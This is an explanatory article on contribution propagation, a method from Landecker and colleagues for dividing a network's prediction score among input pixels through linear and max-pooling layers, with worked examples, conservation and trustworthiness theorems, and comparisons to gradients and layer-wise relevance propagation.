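# Contribution propagation: decomposing a prediction through linear and max-pooling layers

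## The question and its simplest case, the additive classifier

Contribution propagation is a machine learning method for explaining a single prediction of a layered network. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into one number, and the method divides that number among the parts of the input. Each pixel of a photograph gets a positive amount if it pushed the number up and a negative amount if it pushed the number down. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method for HMAX, a family of vision networks with a layout based on the visual cortex. The paper first circulated as a Santa Fe Institute working paper, and the final version appeared at an IEEE symposium on data mining in Singapore in April 2013. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* (2014), Landecker's doctoral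 dissertation at Portland State University, restated the method for a broader class of networks and proved several theorems about it.

The predictions come from binary classifiers, programs that answer a yes-or-no question about a datum. A datum here is a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ); for a grey-scale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel. Most binary classifiers compute a real number, the score, and answer yes (+1) if it is zero or more and no (−1) if it is negative. Landecker follows common practice in reading the score's distance from zero as the classifier's confidence, so a score of 4 is a more confident yes than a score of 1. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the score can be divided among the inputs, and the question is how much of it came from each one.

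The question is why a classifier gave a particular result for a single datum. A hospital, for example, might use a classifier to flag patients at high risk of hypertension. A general description of that classifier would list the features it generally relies on, such as high blood pressure or a history of smoking. Landecker wanted to explain one patient's result. The explanation might be that the classifier rated this patient high risk mostly because the patient smokes and has a blood pressure above 160 over 100, and to a lesser degree because of age. He cites a survey in which medical professionals distrusted diagnostic programs that gave no such reasons, even when the programs were more accurate than physicians.

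A second motive is to find problems in the training data. Suppose someone trains a classifier to find faces, and all the training photographs with faces were taken indoors and the rest outdoors. The classifier can do very well by recognising indoor objects such as bookshelves. Its accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal the problem, but a map of which pixels contributed to the score might.

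### Additive classifiers

For one kind of classifier the question has a short answer. Poulin, Eisner and colleagues (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers*, described a framework named ExplainD for classifiers whose score is a sum with one term per input:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + b

Each function fᵢ depends only on input i, and the bias b is a constant that belongs to no input. The contribution of input i is therefore the term fᵢ(xᵢ). These terms don't have to be estimated, because the classifier already computes them to get the score. Poulin and colleagues built graphical displays of them for three common classifiers (naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine) and used the framework in Proteome Analyst, a web-based system for classifying proteins.

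The functions fᵢ may be curved or stepped. Naive Bayes, for instance, treats the inputs as independent within each class, and its score is the logarithm of the odds. If 40 per cent of high-risk patients smoke and 10 per cent of low-risk patients do, being a smoker adds log(40/10), about 1.39, to a patient's score. This contribution from smoking is the same whatever the patient's blood pressure.

In a linear classifier each function is simply a multiplication. The classifier holds one fixed number per input, the weight wᵢ, and fᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ. The linear support vector machine (SVM) is the case that matters for the vision networks, since Landecker and colleagues put one at the top of theirs. Training an SVM means looking for the boundary between the two classes that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training data on either side. The weights are not always visible in the result, because a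 common way of writing the trained machine keeps some of the training data instead. These retained data are the support vectors v¹, v², and so on, each with a coefficient α, and the score of a new datum x is

score = Σₛ αₛ ⟨vˢ, x⟩ + b

where ⟨vˢ, x⟩ is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Written like this, the score is a sum over training data, which is no help to someone who wants a sum over inputs. But the dot product is itself a sum over inputs, and one can add in either order. Collecting everything that multiplies xᵢ gives

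score = Σᵢ xᵢ (Σₛ αₛ vˢᵢ) + b

The bracketed term is the weight wᵢ, and the contribution of input i is wᵢxᵢ. Landecker and colleagues use this formula at the top of their network. They trained their SVMs with b = 0, so the contributions add up to the score.

As an example, a support vector machine with no bias is trained on two points, (1, 0) in the positive class and (1, −1) in the negative class. Both become support vectors, with coefficients 3 and −2. The input weights are 3·1 − 2·1 = 1 and 3·0 − 2·(−1) = 2, so the score is x₁ + 2x₂, which gives the training points the required +1 and −1. At the new point (5, −2), the inputs contribute 5 and −4, and the score is 1.

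An additive classifier can be split into contributions in more than one way, because adding 3 to f₁ and subtracting 3 from f₂ changes two contributions but leaves every score the same. Linear classifiers avoid this ambiguity by convention, since wᵢxᵢ gives an input of zero a contribution of zero. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) makes the convention explicit by naming a baseline, a reference input to measure from. Each input's contribution is then its weight times its difference from the baseline, and the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction for the actual input and the prediction for the baseline. Landecker's version uses a baseline of zero. If black pixels have the value zero, they can therefore never contribute to a linear score, however much the classifier depends on finding something dark there. If the inputs have been normalised, zero is the average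 value, so a variable near its average contributes almost nothing, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out.

### Contributions and gradients

The main rival at the time was the gradient, which is the list of a score's derivatives, one per input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient as a general explanation. For a yes-or-no problem, the explanation of a datum is the gradient of the probability of yes at that datum. The gradient is appealing because any smooth classifier has one, whether or not the classifier is additive.

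Landecker argued that it is still the wrong quantity, using the score x₁ + 2x₂ at two different data points as his example. The 2013 paper makes the same point with the score 2x₁ + 2x₂.

| Score | Datum | Value of the score | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ | (5, −2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (5, −4) |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | (−3, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | (3, −1) | 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
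| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | (−1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

At (5, −2), the first input contributes toward the decision and the second against it. At (−3, 2), the roles are reversed. The gradient is (1, 2) both times, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, which do not depend on the datum. Using probabilities instead, as Baehrens and colleagues do, would not distinguish the two cases. A standard conversion from score to probability multiplies the whole gradient by a factor that depends only on the score, and the two data have the same score.

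*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) makes the same distinction between sensitivity, which the gradient measures, and attribution, and suggests comparing their units. If the output is a temperature and the input a pressure, a gradient is in degrees per unit of pressure and a contribution is in degrees, so only contributions can add up to the temperature. The paper's own example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), which is additive but not linear. At X₁ = π/2, the first term reaches its maximum of 1 but its derivative is 0, so using the gradient as an attribution would give X₁ no credit for its largest possible contribution. In a regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), gradient methods gave every input with a linear effect a relevance of about one, regardless of its effect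 on the particular prediction.

For a linear score, an input's contribution equals the derivative of the score with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's value.

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) disputes that contributions are the better answer even for linear models. Its example amounts to the score x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the score is 2 and the contributions are 1 and 1. Moving the input in the direction (1, 1) raises both values equally and leaves the score unchanged. Moving it along the gradient, (1, −1), does change the score, and the paper requires an explanation to identify a pattern of inputs that reproduces the prediction. The example is a good reason not to read a map of contributions as a picture of the input pattern that raises the classifier's score. But it does not count against Landecker's method, because he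 wanted to divide the score among the inputs, and the contributions sum to 2 while the gradient's entries sum to 0.

### Why networks need something more

An image classifier such as an SVM usually computes its score from features rather than raw pixels. Features are numbers that a network computes from the pixels, and they record things like whether a certain shape appears anywhere in the picture.

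A network consists of nodes arranged in layers. The bottom layer is the input, with one node per pixel. Every node above it computes one number from the values of a few nodes in the layer just below. Those nodes are its children, and it is their parent; a node can have many parents. Since a simple formula also computes the score from the layer below, Landecker counts the score as one more node at the top.

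Two kinds of node make up the networks that are simplest to analyse. A linear node multiplies each child's value by a weight and adds up the products, just as a linear classifier does. With suitable weights it responds strongly to one particular pattern, say a vertical edge at one spot in the image. A max node outputs the largest of its children's values. If its children are detectors of vertical edges at neighbouring spots, the max node reports the best match in the neighbourhood and drops the information about where it was, which makes the network tolerant of small shifts. Networks that alternate the two are a simplified form of the convolutional networks in wide use for images. (HMAX has max nodes too, but its pattern detectors follow a different, non-linear formula.)

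The SVM at the top is additive in the features, so Poulin and colleagues' definition gives each feature a contribution. These contributions may be of little use to someone looking at a photograph, because they might show that feature 312 supplied most of the score for "face" without showing whether it responded to the face or to the necktie. The definition also cannot be applied directly to the pixels because, as Landecker and colleagues observe, the features are generally not additive functions of the pixels.

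A network with only linear nodes is additive, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A single max node is enough to break this additivity. Suppose max(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). Then its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both totals equal f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). But the first total is 0 + 1 = 1 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2. So no such functions exist, and x₁ has no summand of its own.

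Landecker considered the existing techniques for explaining arbitrary classifiers and rejected each of them. Rule extraction derives general rules from a network's weights, but those rules describe how the network behaves over many data points, not why it classified any particular one as it did. Some methods replace the network with a simpler model, often a decision tree, and explain that model instead. For hard problems the tree can grow so deep that its explanation is a very long chain of conditions, and where the tree fits the network badly, the explanation may be false. Generative models learn what the members of a class look like, and researchers would draw new examples from the class and inspect them, but this gives the same explanation for any two photographs that the model puts in the same class.

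A last group of methods alters the datum. As Landecker describes them, they hold one input fixed, vary all the others, and average the classifier's outputs. The images in the 2013 experiments measured 256 by 256 pixels. If each pixel could only be black or white, holding one fixed would still leave 2 to the power of 65,535 possible images. The average can be estimated from a sample instead, so Landecker's stronger objection is that the explanation then depends on the quality of the sample as well as on the classifier.

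Methods that alter the input treat the network as a black box, even though its owner can inspect all of it and each node's computation is simple enough to decompose by hand. Landecker and his colleagues therefore started with the features' contributions, which the additive formula gives, and worked down one layer at a time, dividing each node's contribution among its children until they reached the pixels.

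## Passing contributions back through linear layers

The method for working down a network starts from one idea: a node contributes to the score if it contributes to its parents and its parents contribute to the score. Landecker and colleagues turned this into a formula in 2013, and the dissertation keeps it:

C(U) = Σ C(U→V) · C(V), summed over every parent V of U

Here C(U) is the contribution of node U to the score, and C(U→V) is U's share in its parent V, meaning the fraction of V's contribution that passes down to U. A node with several parents receives part of its contribution from each. Using the formula requires a contribution for the top node, where the calculation starts, and a way to compute the shares.

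The dissertation derives both for additive networks, in which every node's value is a sum of separate functions of its children, V = f₁(U₁) + f₂(U₂) + …, just like the score of an additive classifier. Linear nodes are the simplest case. Landecker wanted any explanation of an additive network to have three properties:

1. A feature's contribution is the term it adds to the score, as Poulin and colleagues proposed for additive classifiers.
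2. The contributions in every layer add up to the same total (conservation).
3. The explanation is trustworthy, meaning that it follows the network's own computation and does not invent a rationale.

The formulas come from the rule for features and from conservation. Let Y be the top node, whose value is the score, and let Z₁, Z₂, … be the features below it, so that Y = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + …. Each feature contributes its own term, so C(Zᵢ) = fᵢ(Zᵢ), and these contributions add up to Y. By conservation the top layer must have the same total, and Y is its only node, so C(Y) = Y. Each feature has Y as its only parent, so C(Zᵢ) = C(Zᵢ→Y) · Y. Equating the two expressions for C(Zᵢ) gives the share C(Zᵢ→Y) = fᵢ(Zᵢ)/Y.

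Strictly, this argument covers only the connections into the top node. Landecker adopted the same formula for every other connection and then checked whether the three properties still held. His full definition is:

- C(Y) = Y
- C(U) = Σ C(U→V) · C(V), summed over every parent V of U
- C(U→V) = f(U)/V, where f(U) is the term that U adds to V's value

So a child's share in its parent is the part of the parent's value that the child supplied. The last formula is undefined if V is zero, and Landecker's proofs assume that no node has a value of zero. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used the same share formula for weighted sums. It introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of backward rules whose users call contribution "relevance".

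### A worked example

Take a small linear network with three inputs, two nodes in the middle and the score y at the top:

a = x₁ + x₂

c = x₃ − x₁

y = 2a − c

For the input (2, 1, 3), the middle nodes are a = 3 and c = 1, and the score is y = 2·3 − 1 = 5.

The algorithm uses the value of every node, so it runs after the network has classified the datum. It works through the layers from the top down, calculating C(U) for each node U. A node's parents are all in the layer above, so their contributions have already been calculated. In the example, the algorithm starts with C(y) = 5 and passes down the following amounts.

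| Child | Parent | Child's share | Parent's contribution | Amount passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | y | 6/5 | 5 | 6 |
| c | y | −1/5 | 5 | −1 |
| x₁ | a | 2/3 | 6 | 4 |
| x₂ | a | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| x₁ | c | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| x₃ | c | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The middle nodes have one parent each, so their contributions are the two terms in the score, C(a) = 2a = 6 and C(c) = −c = −1. The input x₁ has two parents and receives 4 from a and 2 from c, for a total of 6. The other inputs have one parent each. The contributions of the inputs are (6, 2, −3), which add up to 5.

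The contribution of 2 that x₁ receives from c is positive even though c's own contribution is negative. A larger x₁ makes c smaller, and a smaller c makes the score larger, so x₁'s effect through c counts in favour of the score. In the formula, x₁'s share in c is negative, and a negative share of a negative contribution is positive. Bach and colleagues describe the same sign flip in their rule, which occurs whenever a child's term has the opposite sign to its parent's total.

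One can also follow separate routes through the network. Multiplying the shares along a route from an input to the score gives the fraction of the score that belongs to that route. The example has four routes:

- x₁ through a: 2/3 × 6/5 = 4/5
- x₁ through c: −2 × −1/5 = 2/5
- x₂ through a: 1/3 × 6/5 = 2/5
- x₃ through c: 3 × −1/5 = −3/5

The fractions add up to 1, and an input's contribution is the score times the sum of the fractions for its routes. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, build a general theory on these routes, which they call walks. In their theory, a share behaves like a conditional probability, and the fraction for a route is a product of shares, just as the probability of a sequence of events can be a product of conditional probabilities. Shares and fractions follow the laws of probability, except that they can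 be negative.

The algorithm computes the contributions without listing every route. A network with 100 inputs, three middle layers of 100 nodes and one output has 100 million routes if every node is connected to the whole layer below. It has only 30,100 connections, and the algorithm uses each one once. Xiong and colleagues show that this backward pass is a case of message passing, a standard technique for adding up probabilities without enumerating every combination.

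### Shares below zero and above one

The shares in c are −2 and 3. They add up to 1, but the 2013 paper did not allow either of them. Landecker and colleagues required every share to lie between 0 and 1, so that the shares in a node formed a distribution over its children. They interpreted a share as the fraction of the parent's value due to the child. The dissertation still requires shares to add up to 1, but allows them to be negative or greater than 1.

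The limits caused no problems in the 2013 network because of the kinds of node it had. Its pattern detectors measured how closely their children's values matched a stored pattern, and Landecker and colleagues gave each child a positive share, which was larger for a closer match. At max nodes, they gave everything to the largest child. At the support vector machine, they took each feature's contribution directly from the additive formula instead of using shares. This was the only step that introduced negative amounts, and below it a negative contribution could only split into smaller negative ones.

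Linear nodes can't work under those limits if their weights or inputs have mixed signs. In the example, c has a contribution of −1, so if shares had to lie between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₃ could each receive only between −1 and 0 from it. Substituting x₃ − x₁ for c in the score turns −c into x₁ − x₃. Judging by these terms, x₁ should receive 2 and x₃ should receive −3.

However, a large share does not always mean a large contribution. If x₃ were 2.01 instead of 3, c would be 0.01 and x₃'s share in it would be 201. But c would contribute only −0.01 to the score, so x₃'s contribution would be 201 × −0.01 = −2.01. In a linear network, a parent value close to zero makes the share larger and the parent's contribution smaller by the same factor, so the two effects cancel exactly.

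### Conservation

Landecker proved one theorem for each of the three properties. Theorem 1, which is about the features, holds because a feature's only parent is Y, so its contribution is fᵢ(Zᵢ)/Y × Y = fᵢ(Zᵢ).

Conservation depends on Lemma 1, by which the shares in any one parent add up to 1. If V is the sum of the terms fᵢ(Uᵢ), then dividing each term by V and adding the results gives V/V = 1. The contributions a node passes down therefore add up to its own contribution.

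Theorem 2 is that the contributions in every layer add up to the score. The proof goes down the network one layer at a time, starting at the top, where the theorem holds because C(Y) = Y. Now suppose that the contributions in some layer add up to the score. By Lemma 1, the amounts leaving each parent in that layer add up to the parent's contribution, so all the amounts passed to the layer below add up to the score. Each child's contribution is the sum of the amounts it receives, so the contributions in the lower layer add up to the score too.

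In the example, the amounts on the four lower connections are 4, 2, 2 and −3. They sum to 6, 2 and −3 when grouped by child, and to 6 and −1 when grouped by parent, so the total is 5 in both cases.

Theorems 1 and 2 hold for all additive networks, including those with curved or stepped functions, as long as no node is zero and there are no biases. But the proof of Theorem 2 uses only the fact that the shares add up to 1, so any other shares that add up to 1 would also conserve the score.

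The simplest alternative is to divide each node's contribution equally among its children. In the example, a and c would get 2.5 each, and the inputs would get 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25. These add up to 5, but the division depends only on how the nodes are connected, so a score of 5 would be divided the same way even if the weights changed sign.

Bach and colleagues give another counterexample, in which each child's share is proportional to the absolute value of its term. The terms in y are 6 and −1, so a gets 6/7 of the score and c gets 1/7. Applying the same rule down to the inputs gives them about 3.14, 1.43 and 0.43. This division uses the weights and the values, and it adds up to 5. But every contribution has the same sign as the score, so x₃ appears to support the result even though it can only lower y. Bach and colleagues conclude that conservation alone doesn't guarantee that a division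 is unique or meaningful.

They suggest that further constraints might help. For example, if a node's contribution and value are both positive, a child that adds a larger positive term to that value should receive at least as much of the contribution as a child that adds a smaller one. Equal division satisfies this constraint too, because it gives every child the same amount.

Methods used in practice can also conserve the same total but divide it differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about LRP and two later methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions from a baseline. Checking that a map of contributions adds up to the score is a good way to catch a programming error, but a correct sum is poor evidence that the map is right.

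### Trustworthiness in linear networks

Trustworthiness is harder to prove because it is harder to define. Landecker saw a paradox in trying to prove it. Showing that an explanation follows a network's logic requires knowing that logic, but anyone who already had a reliable way to find it would not need a new method.

His way around this was to look for a network whose explanation is known in advance. A network with only linear nodes qualifies, because it collapses into a single linear classifier, whatever its depth. In the example, substituting for a and c gives

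y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₃ − x₁) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃

This is an ordinary additive classifier, so each input's contribution is its weight times its value: 3·2 = 6, 2·1 = 2 and −1·3 = −3. The algorithm computed the same contributions by working through a and c. By Theorem 3, contribution propagation gives every node in any linear network the contribution it would have if the score were written directly as a linear function of that node's layer.

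The proof also works down from the top. The layer of features is covered by Theorem 1. For the next step, suppose the theorem holds for a layer with nodes V₁, V₂, …. This means that the score is Y = Σⱼ αⱼVⱼ for some weights αⱼ, and that C(Vⱼ) = αⱼVⱼ. Each of these nodes is a weighted sum of the nodes U₁, U₂, … in the layer below:

Vⱼ = Σᵢ βⱼᵢUᵢ

with βⱼᵢ = 0 if Uᵢ and Vⱼ are not connected. Substituting this into the score and collecting everything that multiplies Uᵢ gives

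Y = Σᵢ γᵢUᵢ, where γᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼβⱼᵢ

So in the collapsed network, the contribution of Uᵢ is γᵢUᵢ. In the deep network, Uᵢ's share in Vⱼ is βⱼᵢUᵢ/Vⱼ, and the algorithm gives

C(Uᵢ) = Σⱼ (βⱼᵢUᵢ/Vⱼ) · αⱼVⱼ = Σⱼ αⱼβⱼᵢUᵢ = γᵢUᵢ

Vⱼ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, and the two contributions are equal. Repeating this step layer by layer carries the contributions back to the inputs.

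In the example, the top layer gives a a weight of 2 and c a weight of −1, and x₁ has a weight of 1 in a and −1 in c. The collapsed weight of x₁ is therefore 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. It does not depend on the values a = 3 and c = 1.

Theorem 3 is a much stricter test than conservation. We can apply it to the two alternative rules by dividing the score once through the two-layer network and once directly in the collapsed version. Every division in the table adds up to 5, apart from rounding.

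| Rule for the shares | Two-layer network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution propagation | (6, 2, −3) | (6, 2, −3) |
| Equal shares | (2.5, 1.25, 1.25) | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |
| In proportion to size, ignoring sign | (3.14, 1.43, 0.43) | (2.73, 0.91, 1.36) |

With equal shares, x₁ gets more than the other inputs in the two-layer network only because it has two parents. If the rule ignores signs, x₃ ranks as the least important input in one version but above x₂ in the other. Under either rule, the explanation changes even though the function and the datum stay the same.

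Theorem 3 also implies that two linear networks with the same collapsed form always get the same explanation. For instance, one could replace a and c with the nodes p = 3x₁ − x₃ and q = x₂, and compute the score as p + 2q. At (2, 1, 3) the new nodes have the values 3 and 1 and contribute 3 and 2 to the score, but the inputs still contribute 6, 2 and −3.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes a general version of this requirement, called implementation invariance, which says that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should have identical explanations. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which weights it reaches. Gradients meet the requirement automatically. The paper argues that LRP and DeepLIFT do not, because they replace gradients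 with ratios of finite differences, and the chain rule, which combines gradients across layers, doesn't hold for those ratios.

The z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance only to children that add a positive term, can fail the requirement badly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a change to an image network that exposes this failure. In the original network, some regions of the input have no connection to the output being explained. The change adds two nodes that collect signals from those regions and feed them into the output with opposite signs, so that the signals cancel. The network computes the same function as before, but the z⁺ rule now assigns nearly all the relevance to regions that have no effect on the output.

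We can do the same to the small network by adding a fourth input x₄ with the value 1 and two nodes that both compute 54x₄. The score becomes 2a − c plus one of these nodes minus the other, so it is still 5 whatever x₄ is. Its positive terms are now 6 and 54, so the z⁺ rule would send 54/60 of the score, or 4.5, to x₄. Contribution propagation gives the two new nodes 54 and −54, so x₄ receives a total of 0.

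### What Theorem 3 assumes

The proof assumes that weight times value is the right explanation of a single linear layer. Theorem 3 extends that explanation to deep linear networks but does not independently justify it. Other explanations would also pass the collapse test. For example, one could multiply the collapsed weights, 3, 2 and −1, by 5/4 to get contributions of 3.75, 2.5 and −1.25. These add up to the score and are the same for every network that computes this function. They violate only the requirement that a feature's contribution equal the term it adds.

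Many researchers regard that requirement as obvious. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for example, treats it as apparent that an input to a linear model contributes its weight times its value, and presents LRP as a generalisation of this. It is a reasonable starting point for dividing up a score, though it depends on where zero is on each input's scale. But Theorem 3 provides no argument against preferring the gradient for a linear classifier, as the paper on El Niño forecasts does.

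The other assumption is that every node is linear. This is a severe restriction, because a deep linear network can do no more than a single linear classifier, so there is little reason to build one for classification. The networks Landecker wanted to explain also have max nodes, which are not even additive.

He wanted a version of Theorem 3 for additive networks in general, but reported that he had none. He said the difficulty was knowing what to prove, rather than how to prove it. An additive function of additive functions is usually not additive, so there is no collapsed classifier to compare with. For instance, expanding y = (x₁ + x₂)² produces the term 2x₁x₂, which depends on both inputs. Contribution propagation assigns x₁ its own square plus half of the mixed term, or x₁² + x₁x₂. No theorem shows that this split is correct, though it seems fair.

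Additive networks that compute the same function can give different contributions, which rules out one natural candidate for the missing theorem. For example, one additive network can compute the product x₁x₂ of two positive inputs by adding their logarithms and taking the exponential of the sum. Another can compute s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and then the score s²/4 − d²/4. At (2, 8), both networks give a score of 16. In the first network, x₁ has a share of ln 2/ln 16, or one quarter, so x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes 12. In the second network, s contributes 25 and d contributes −9. The input x₁ receives 5 from s and 3 from d, and x₂ receives 20 from s and −12 from d, so each input contributes 8.

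## Passing contributions back through max-pooling layers

Max nodes aren't additive, so the share formula for additive nodes doesn't apply. Landecker and colleagues gave them a separate rule in 2013. The child with the largest value receives the node's whole contribution, and the other children receive nothing. If r children tie for the largest value, each receives 1/r of the contribution. They reasoned that a max node works like a switch, connecting one child to the layer above and disconnecting the rest.

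LRP researchers call this rule winner-take-all. It conserves the score, but so does an equal split, so choosing winner-take-all requires another justification.

### The linear/max network

In his dissertation, Landecker applies the rule to a small image classifier that alternates linear and max layers. The S layers are named after the simple cells of the visual cortex, and the C layers after the complex cells.

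| Layer | Type | What each node computes |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | linear | The response to an edge in one of four orientations, at one place in the image |
| C1 | max | The largest value in a 4 by 4 block of S1 nodes with the same orientation |
| S2 | linear | The response to one of two shapes, ∨ or ∧, in a 5 by 5 block of C1 positions |
| C2 | max | The largest S2 value for one of the shapes, anywhere in the image |
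| Classifier | linear SVM without a bias | The score, from the two C2 values |

The linear layers fit the additive framework already. To fit the max layers in, Landecker rewrites a max node U with children W₁, W₂, … as a sum:

U = δ₁W₁ + δ₂W₂ + …

δⱼ is 1 for the child with the maximum value and 0 for the others. If r children tie, each of them has δⱼ = 1/r, and the sum of the terms δⱼWⱼ still equals the maximum. The additive formula would give child j a share of δⱼWⱼ/U. Wⱼ equals U whenever δⱼ is nonzero, so this share equals δⱼ, which is the 2013 rule.

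This sum is consistent with the earlier proof that no sum of separate functions equals a maximum. Each δ depends on the values of all the children, so δⱼWⱼ is not a function of Wⱼ alone. The sum is additive only if we treat the δs as constants, and they are constant only while the same children have the maximum value.

The running example needs two more linear nodes and two max nodes to become a network of this kind:

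b = 2x₂ − x₃

d = x₂ − x₃

p = max(a, b)

q = max(c, d)

y = 2p − q

The nodes a = x₁ + x₂ and c = x₃ − x₁ are unchanged. For the input (2, 1, 3), the new linear nodes are b = −1 and d = −2. Since a = 3 and c = 1, a is the maximum in the first pool and c is the maximum in the second. The score is 2·3 − 1 = 5, as before.

Node p contributes 6, which it passes back to a, and node q contributes −1, which it passes back to c. Nodes b and d receive nothing, so they pass nothing on. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the linear network, and the inputs again contribute 6, 2 and −3.

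### Why fixed winners make the network linear

With a and c as the winners, the score is 2a − c, or 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃. Other inputs may produce other winners, and each combination has its own linear formula.

| Winners | Score |
|---|---|
| a and c | 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ |
| a and d | 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
| b and c | x₁ + 4x₂ − 3x₃ |
| b and d | 3x₂ − x₃ |

The first formula holds where a > b and c > d, that is, where x₁ + x₃ > x₂ and 2x₃ > x₁ + x₂. In that region the max nodes always select a and c, so the network behaves as a deep linear network. By Theorem 3, contribution propagation therefore agrees with the collapsed version for every datum in the region.

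Landecker carries this out for the five-layer network in an appendix. He replaces every max node with its δs, multiplies out the nested sums and groups the terms by pixel. The score becomes a weighted sum of pixels, Y = Σₕ γₕxₕ. Each γₕ is the sum, over all routes from pixel h to the score, of the product of the weights and δs along the route. Any route through a losing node adds zero. The contribution of pixel h is γₕxₕ.

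The number γₕ is also the derivative of the score with respect to pixel h, because a small enough change in the image doesn't change any of the winners. So on a network of linear and max nodes, contribution propagation gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, except at an exact tie. Two such networks therefore have the same contributions if they compute the same function at and near the datum. This extends the collapse test from linear networks to linear/max ones.

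In a network without biases, these products also have a simple interpretation. Multiplying every input by the same positive number multiplies every node's value by that number, which can't change the order of the values in a pool. If we fade a photograph in from all zeros to full brightness, the winners, and therefore the γs, stay the same throughout. So γₕxₕ is the amount that pixel h adds to the score over the fade. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the same property to derive input times gradient for a related class of networks. They expand the score to first order around a point very close to zero and find that the expansion has no remainder.

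### ReLU as a maximum with zero

That class consists of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in image classifiers. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its children and outputs max(z, 0), so it is a max node with two children, z and the constant 0.

Winner-take-all works whether z is positive or negative. If z is positive, it receives the ReLU's whole contribution and divides it like any other linear node. If z is negative, the maximum is the constant zero. The ReLU's contribution is then always zero, because a node with the value zero adds nothing to its parents, so the rule avoids the awkward result of assigning part of the score to a constant.

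Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat linear, ReLU and max nodes together by putting a gate on every connection. The gate is open if the parent is linear, if it is a ReLU with a positive sum, or if it is a max node and the child supplies the maximum. They prove that, for networks of these nodes, the plain LRP rule, which has the same share formula as contribution propagation, equals input times gradient. The proof requires that no hidden linear node has the value zero and that the input isn't at a switching point.

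ReLUs also make ties much more common. Landecker found that r was almost always 1 in the linear/max network, but a pool whose children are ReLUs can easily contain only zeros, in which case all its children tie. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that this happens in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and that small changes to the photograph don't break the tie. These ties do no harm, because a pool with the value zero has no contribution to divide among its children.

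### What happens when the winner changes

The score of a linear/max network changes continuously with its inputs, but the contributions can jump. In the running example, if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 stay fixed while x₃ decreases from 3, nodes c and d have equal values at x₃ = 1.5.

| x₃ | Winner of the second pool | Score | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | c | 6.49 | (6, 2, −1.51) |
| 1.50 | tie | 6.50 | (5, 1.5, 0) |
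| 1.49 | d | 6.49 | (4, 1, 1.49) |

The first and last rows have almost the same input and exactly the same score, yet x₃ counts against the score in the first and in favour of it in the last. This partly reflects the network's real behaviour, since the score peaks at x₃ = 1.5 and raising x₃ therefore increases the score below that point and lowers it above. But someone comparing the maps of two nearly identical photographs would struggle to tell such a change from an error.

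Gibaru and Nyiri calculate the size of these jumps in general. The changes always sum to zero, as −2, −1 and +3 do here, because the total must equal the score. The jump vanishes only if the pool contributes nothing or if the two tied children would pass a contribution down to the inputs in the same way. At the tie, Gibaru and Nyiri assign the whole range of explanations between the two sides. Landecker's 1/r rule gives the midpoint of that range.

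ReLUs also cause jumps in the contributions. Suppose a ReLU computes max(x₃ − x₁, 0) and feeds the score directly, with x₁ = 2. At x₃ = 1.99 the ReLU outputs 0, and neither input contributes through it. At x₃ = 2.01 it outputs only 0.01, but x₃ contributes 2.01 and x₁ contributes −2. The size of the jump depends on the amounts that cancel inside the node, however small the change in the input.

These jumps occur in practice. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the input of VGG-16, the map from the plain rule changed by 1.5 per cent, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. All the rules used winner-take-all at the pools, so the difference probably comes mostly from the ReLUs. In their analysis, the z⁺ rule stays continuous when a single ReLU switches on, but any of the rules can jump when a pool's winner changes.

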